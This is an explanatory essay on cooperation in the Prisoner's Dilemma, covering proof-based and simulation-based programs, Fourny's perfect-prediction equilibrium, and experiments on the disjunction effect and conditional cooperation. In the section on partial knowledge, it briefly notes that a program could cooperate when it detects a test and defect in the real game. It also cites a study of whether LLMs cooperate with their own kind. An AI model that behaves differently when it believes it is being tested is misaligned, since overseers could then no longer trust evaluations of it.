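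Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each must first find a proof that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a proof system can show that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If "both copies cooperate" were provable, each copy would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable.

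Programs of this kind don't always cooperate with each other. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code produces CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. How the two play against each other was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it for their proof system. The programs contain no payoffs, so swapping the two words in any proof gives another proof of the same length, and the programs must therefore make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, because it would need a proof that the defector will cooperate, which is false. So DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

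Simulation can also work if something stops the regress. The program in Oesterheld (2018), *Robust program equilibrium*, cooperates without simulating its opponent with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other until one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating further. Every program in the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

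A program that always defects can exploit the outright cooperation. If the probability of outright cooperation is e, the defector expects 3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e, compared with 2 for cooperating. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's table, the pair is therefore an equilibrium as long as e is no more than one half.

### Partial knowledge of the other player

Few players can read each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues therefore study programs that receive only some information about their opponents. They prove that if each player can always change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the larger game has the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the base game. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection. Their example is a program that its opponent can test only on sample inputs. If the program can tell a test from the real game, it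 can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.

Information about the other player helps players cooperate only if it would change when that player's behaviour changed. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a model with this kind of information. Each player observes a noisy measure of how much their two policies differ, and cooperates if the measure is below a threshold that the player has chosen. In some equilibria, the thresholds are so low that the players defect even against exact copies. In others, both players choose the same higher threshold and sometimes cooperate. A player who lowers their threshold to defect more often also makes the policies less alike, which makes the other player less likely to cooperate.

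*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) builds similarity into the player's reasoning by assuming that a player who considers changing strategy expects the other to make the same change with probability b and otherwise to keep its current strategy. With the payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's table, switching from mutual defection to cooperation has an expected payoff of 2b, compared with 1 for continuing to defect. The only equilibrium is cooperation if b is above one half and defection if b is below it.

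The order of the payoffs doesn't determine this threshold. With the payoffs 10, 3, 1 and 0, mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium at any value of b. Even if b is 1, two players who must use the same strategy do better if each cooperates with probability 2/3, independently of the other. Each then expects about 3.67, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation.

*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies a four-player version of the dilemma in which players commit to policies. Each player has 20 tokens. Contributing a token subtracts 1 from its owner's payoff and adds 0.4 to every player's, including the owner's. Contributing nothing is therefore dominant, but everyone gets 32 if all contribute everything and only 20 if nobody contributes. A policy sets a player's contribution based on the others' total contribution. In simulations that started with players who never contributed,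 more effective policies gradually replaced the original ones. The typical policy ended up close to contributing the average of the others' contributions, rounded down.

The simulations always used the highest consistent contributions, an assumption that favours cooperation. When everyone matches the average, for example, it is consistent for all to contribute 20 tokens or for all to contribute none.

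### Fourny's equilibrium under perfect prediction

In Fourny's *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017), both players predict perfectly but still choose single moves. Fourny assumes that the players are rational and know the outcome in advance, and that this would still have been true if either player had chosen differently. He then eliminates every outcome that conflicts with these assumptions.

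In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the elimination takes two steps. First, defecting guarantees a player at least 1, so a player who foresaw getting 0 for cooperating would have defected instead. This eliminates both unequal outcomes. Second, a player who cooperates can now end up only at mutual cooperation, where each player gets 2. A player who foresaw mutual defection would therefore have cooperated, which eliminates mutual defection and leaves only mutual cooperation.

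The second step is controversial because it compares a payoff of 1 with a payoff of 2, whereas the dominance argument would hold the other player's defection fixed and compare 1 with 0. Fourny rejects the view that the other player's move would have stayed the same if the player had chosen differently. He also distinguishes his theory from the evidential rule. In his theory, a player's choice is more than evidence about the prediction, because the prediction would have been different if the choice had been.

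Fourny says that the players needn't be perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are. But a player with this belief will cooperate even with someone who doesn't share it, and that person can defect and get a payoff of 3. Tennenholtz's program is safer, because it checks its opponent before cooperating.

When Fourny's equilibrium exists, it is unique, and no other outcome is better for both players. But some games, including Chicken, don't have one. Each driver can guarantee S by swerving, which eliminates the crash. After that, going straight can lead only to T, so the second step eliminates every outcome that gives either driver less than T. They can't both get T, so no outcome is left. The theory excludes ties, so it doesn't apply directly to the two-by-two number game, but the result is the same whichever way a small change to the payoffs breaks the tie between R and S.

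Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015), in *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, present a version for games in which players move in sequence, where an equilibrium always exists. In one of their examples, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, which leaves both with 0, or trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, which gives each of them 1, or take advantage, which gives her 2 and him −1. By the usual reasoning, Mary would take advantage, so Peter refuses, as Hume's farmer did. Fourny and colleagues argue that if Mary were going to take advantage, Peter would have foreseen it and refused. They conclude that she cooperates and he trusts her.

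This requires more of Mary than the evidential rule does. She already knows that Peter trusted her when she chooses, so an evidential reasoner in her place would take the 2.

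## What people do when they know the other player's choice

Experimenters can put real people in Mary's position by showing them the other player's move before they choose. Defection is dominant in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, so players who care only about their own payoff should defect whether or not they learn the move. Under the statistician Leonard Savage's more general "sure-thing principle," if you would make the same choice whether or not something is true, you should also make it when you don't know. Binmore's argument about Tanya relies on the same idea.

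Different kinds of player would leave different patterns in the data:

| Player | Doesn't know the move | Knows the other cooperated | Knows the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the dominance argument | defects | defects | defects |
| Follows the evidential rule and expects a similar partner | cooperates | defects | defects |
| Likes to return cooperation | depends on what they expect | cooperates | defects |

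Someone who simply fails to think the two cases through could behave in the same way as the evidential reasoner.

### Telling players what the other did

In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported that many of their subjects defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it. Psychologists call this the disjunction effect.

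*Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* (2026) describes a replication with 72 college students. Each played 150 rounds with payoffs that varied but always had the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In 50 rounds the students learned that their opponent had cooperated, in 50 that the opponent had defected, and in 50 they learned nothing. They cooperated 30% of the time after learning of cooperation, 20% after learning of defection, and 36% when they knew nothing. (The opponents didn't exist, although the students thought they were playing other people on a local network.)

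The effect is best measured by comparing 36%, the cooperation rate when people don't know the other player's choice, with 30%, the higher of the two rates when they do. The paper instead compares 36% with the average of those two rates, which gives an effect of about 11 percentage points. Optimism alone could produce a gap of that kind. Suppose people cooperate 50% of the time with a known cooperator and 10% of the time with a known defector. If they think the other player is 90% likely to cooperate, they should cooperate 46% of the time when they don't know. That is 16 points above the average of 50% and 10%, but it is consistent behavior. Optimism can't raise cooperation above the higher of the two rates, so the real anomaly in the replication is 6 points, which is statistically reliable but small.

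Shafir and Tversky interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in the same way. Someone might take both boxes whether they see a million in the opaque box or see that it is empty, but take only the opaque box when it is closed. Shafir and Tversky regarded this as a failure to consider each case properly. But with a good predictor, someone following the evidential rule would make the same choices, so the pattern alone doesn't show that anyone has reasoned badly.

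### When the second player sees the first move

Brandts and Charness (1998), in *Hot vs. Cold*, had students in Barcelona play either a Prisoner's Dilemma or Chicken, with one player moving first. The payoffs T, R, P and S were 1,600, 1,200, 800 and 400 pesetas in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 1,400, 1,200, 400 and 600 in Chicken. A dollar was worth about 150 pesetas. Each student played once in each role, with different partners, and did not learn the result of the first game before playing the second.

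In some sessions, the second player saw the first move and then replied. In others, the second player chose a reply to each possible move in advance, which amounts to choosing a policy. The first player couldn't see this policy, so there was nothing to gain by making it threatening. These are the numbers of second players who cooperated:

| Game | Method | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
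| Prisoner's Dilemma | saw the move | 10 of 27 (37%) | 7 of 97 (7%) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | chose in advance | 16 of 34 (47%) | 3 of 34 (9%) |
| Chicken | saw the move | 22 of 40 (55%) | 35 of 40 (88%) |
| Chicken | chose in advance | 16 of 38 (42%) | 34 of 38 (89%) |

(The paper's text gives 21 instead of 22 for one of these figures, but its tables add up to 22.)

Second players' choices differed most between the two games after the first player defected. Almost nobody then cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is to defect, while almost everybody did in Chicken, where the best reply is to cooperate. After the first player cooperated, the best reply in both games was to defect, yet about half of the second players in Chicken and somewhat fewer in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated. Brandts and Charness found no significant difference between the choices players made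 in reply to an observed move and those they made in advance for each possible move.

The replies also determined what first players could earn. In the sessions where second players saw the move, first players in the Prisoner's Dilemma averaged 696 pesetas when they cooperated and 858 when they defected. In Chicken, they averaged 930 when they cooperated and 1,275 when they defected. A first player in Chicken could therefore profit from being seen to defect, just as a predictee can profit from being predictable. Even so, half of the first players cooperated.

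Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, tested another version of Chicken with 94 students in Bari. Two cooperators shared 20,000 lire equally, a lone defector took three quarters, and two defectors got nothing. The students said how they would reply to each move, and could give a probability instead of a definite choice. In reply to a defection, 83% leaned towards cooperating, while 61% leaned towards defecting in reply to cooperation. Across both replies, 53% of students did the opposite of the other player, 30% cooperated either way, 6% defected either way and 5% matched the other's move.

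In both experiments, few people would give up money to punish a defector in Chicken. About 11% of the Bari students leaned towards doing so, as did 9 of the 78 second players in Barcelona. When the stakes are this small, someone who plays Chicken against an ordinary person is therefore unlikely to meet a predictor who would rather get nothing than give way.

Returning cooperation was somewhat more common in Barcelona than in Bari, perhaps because of the payoffs. In Bari, the players received 20,000 lire between them unless both defected, so a student who returned cooperation gave 5,000 lire to the other player without changing the total. In the Barcelona version of Chicken, a second player who returned cooperation gave up 200 pesetas and the first player gained 600. Neugebauer and colleagues suggest that people in other experiments cooperate partly because it increases the total, a motive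 that had no role in their game.

### Concern for the other player

If people return cooperation because they care about the other player's payoff, they should do it less when they give up more by doing so or when it helps the other player less. If they do it on principle, these amounts should matter little. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) tested this with 138 people in the United States, who played eight Prisoner's Dilemmas online and chose a reply to each possible first move. The payoff for mutual cooperation was always 500 points, while the other payoffs varied.

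Only 13% of the participants matched the first player's choice, whether cooperation or defection, in all eight games. Another 13% always defected, and the remaining 74% changed their policy at least once. They were more likely to return cooperation when defecting would gain them less or would reduce the first player's payoff more.

A simple model of inequality aversion predicts this. Suppose that a player dislikes being ahead, and that each point of the lead feels like losing β points. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth T − β(T − S), so the player returns cooperation if

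β > (T − R) / (T − S).

Across the eight games, this threshold ranges from 0.17 to 0.48. For a player whose β is 0.3, defecting against a cooperator is worth 447 when T is 600 and S is 90, which is less than the 500 from cooperating. If mutual defection pays 200, the player's payoffs have the order of a Stag Hunt. If T rises to 800, defecting is worth 587, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma again. The same person can therefore cooperate in one game and defect in the other, even though their β hasn't changed.

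Brandts and Charness found that behaviour was fairly consistent when the payoffs stayed the same. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, some students moved first and later responded to a first player who had cooperated. All five who had cooperated as first players cooperated again, compared with only 8 of the 26 who had defected. This fits the idea that people differ in how much they care about others, though the first group is tiny.

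Concern for others can explain why some people cooperate with a known cooperator, but not why more people cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice. If someone prefers to defect whether the other player cooperates or defects, even after counting the other player's payoff, defecting is dominant for them. They have no reason to cooperate when they don't know the other player's choice unless they think it is connected with their own.

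The data in *Accounting the Role of Prosociality in the Disjunction Effect* fit this distinction only partly. More than a week before the game, the students had divided money between themselves and someone else. Those who had been more generous cooperated more in all three conditions, so concern for others affected the general level of cooperation. But it was also related to the anomaly. The 12 least generous students cooperated about equally often whether they knew the other player had cooperated or didn't know the move, while the other students cooperated about 7 percentage points more often when they didn't know. Perhaps not knowing the move leads people to give the other player's payoff more weight. Their own payoffs would then change with what they know, and the sure-thing principle wouldn't apply in its simple form.

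The paper also fits a model of response times, in which a player starts with some leaning and accumulates reasons until one choice wins. On average, the students' starting point was about the same whether they knew that the other player had cooperated or didn't know the other's choice, but the pull towards defection while they were deciding was weaker when they didn't know. This suggests that the anomaly comes mainly from how people weigh their options rather than from a more cooperative first impulse, though it doesn't show what they were thinking.

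### Imagined influence and incomplete reasoning

In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) recount several explanations that Shafir and Tversky considered. One is that people look for a definite reason to choose. A player who knows that the other cooperated can defect to get the highest payoff, and one who knows that the other defected can defect to avoid the lowest. A player who doesn't know the other's choice has no such clear reason and may find mutual cooperation more attractive. Another explanation is "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if their choice could influence the other player's, even though they know it can't.

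Hristova and Grinberg tested whether complicated payoffs or quasi-magical thinking could be responsible. Their participants played against a computer program, which supposedly tried to maximise its own payoff. Some games had awkward payoffs, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32 for T, R, P and S, and others had round ones, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. In a second experiment, the instructions added that the program had fixed all its moves before the session began. The participants cooperated at these rates:

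| Experiment | Payoffs | Move unknown | Program cooperated | Program defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (33 people) | awkward | 27% | 11% | 12% |
| First (33 people) | round | 20% | 16% | 6% |
| Second, moves fixed in advance (27 people) | awkward | 21% | 12% | 7% |
| Second, moves fixed in advance (27 people) | round | 14% | 16% | 10% |

With awkward payoffs in the first experiment, people cooperated significantly more when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew it was cooperation or knew it was defection. This didn't happen in any other case. Hristova and Grinberg conclude that complexity is a major cause of the disjunction effect, and that the second experiment's results also fit quasi-magical thinking.

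That conclusion is stronger than the numbers justify. With awkward payoffs in the second experiment, people still cooperated 9 percentage points more often when they didn't know the other player's move than when they knew the other player had cooperated. With so few participants, a real gap can fail to reach significance, and Hristova and Grinberg don't report a test of whether the gaps differed between conditions. The second group also spent less time looking at the payoffs, about 1.4 seconds per game versus 2.1, so the new instruction may have changed more than beliefs about influence.

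Using a computer does help to separate the explanations, because people have little reason to care whether a program gets its points. A disjunction effect against a program is therefore unlikely to depend on kindness. Eye-tracking also showed that participants who knew the program's move looked mainly at the payoffs they could still get. They seem to have treated the table as a single column, which makes the advantage of defecting easier to see.

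The instruction about timing should matter to someone who thinks their choice can influence the program, but not to an evidential reasoner, since one-boxers in Newcomb's problem take one box even though the predictor has already acted. With the payoffs in these games, an evidential reasoner should cooperate if the program is more than about 58% likely to make the same choice as the player. But the participants had no particular reason to think that the program would choose as they did, so the experiment is a better test of imagined influence than of evidential reasoning.

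Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found evidence of the disjunction effect by asking people what they believed the other player would do, instead of telling them what the other had done. This is hard to explain as evidential reasoning. Stating a guess gives a player no new information about the other's move, so an evidential reasoner who would cooperate beforehand should still cooperate afterwards. The result makes more sense if some people hadn't considered how they would respond to each possible move until the question prompted them to.

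To test whether anyone cooperates for evidential reasons, an experimenter would have to vary how similar the players are while keeping the payoffs and timing the same. Evidential reasoners should cooperate more with a partner who is more likely to choose as they do, but only while they don't know that partner's choice. People who care more about those similar to them should also return a similar partner's cooperation more often after seeing it.
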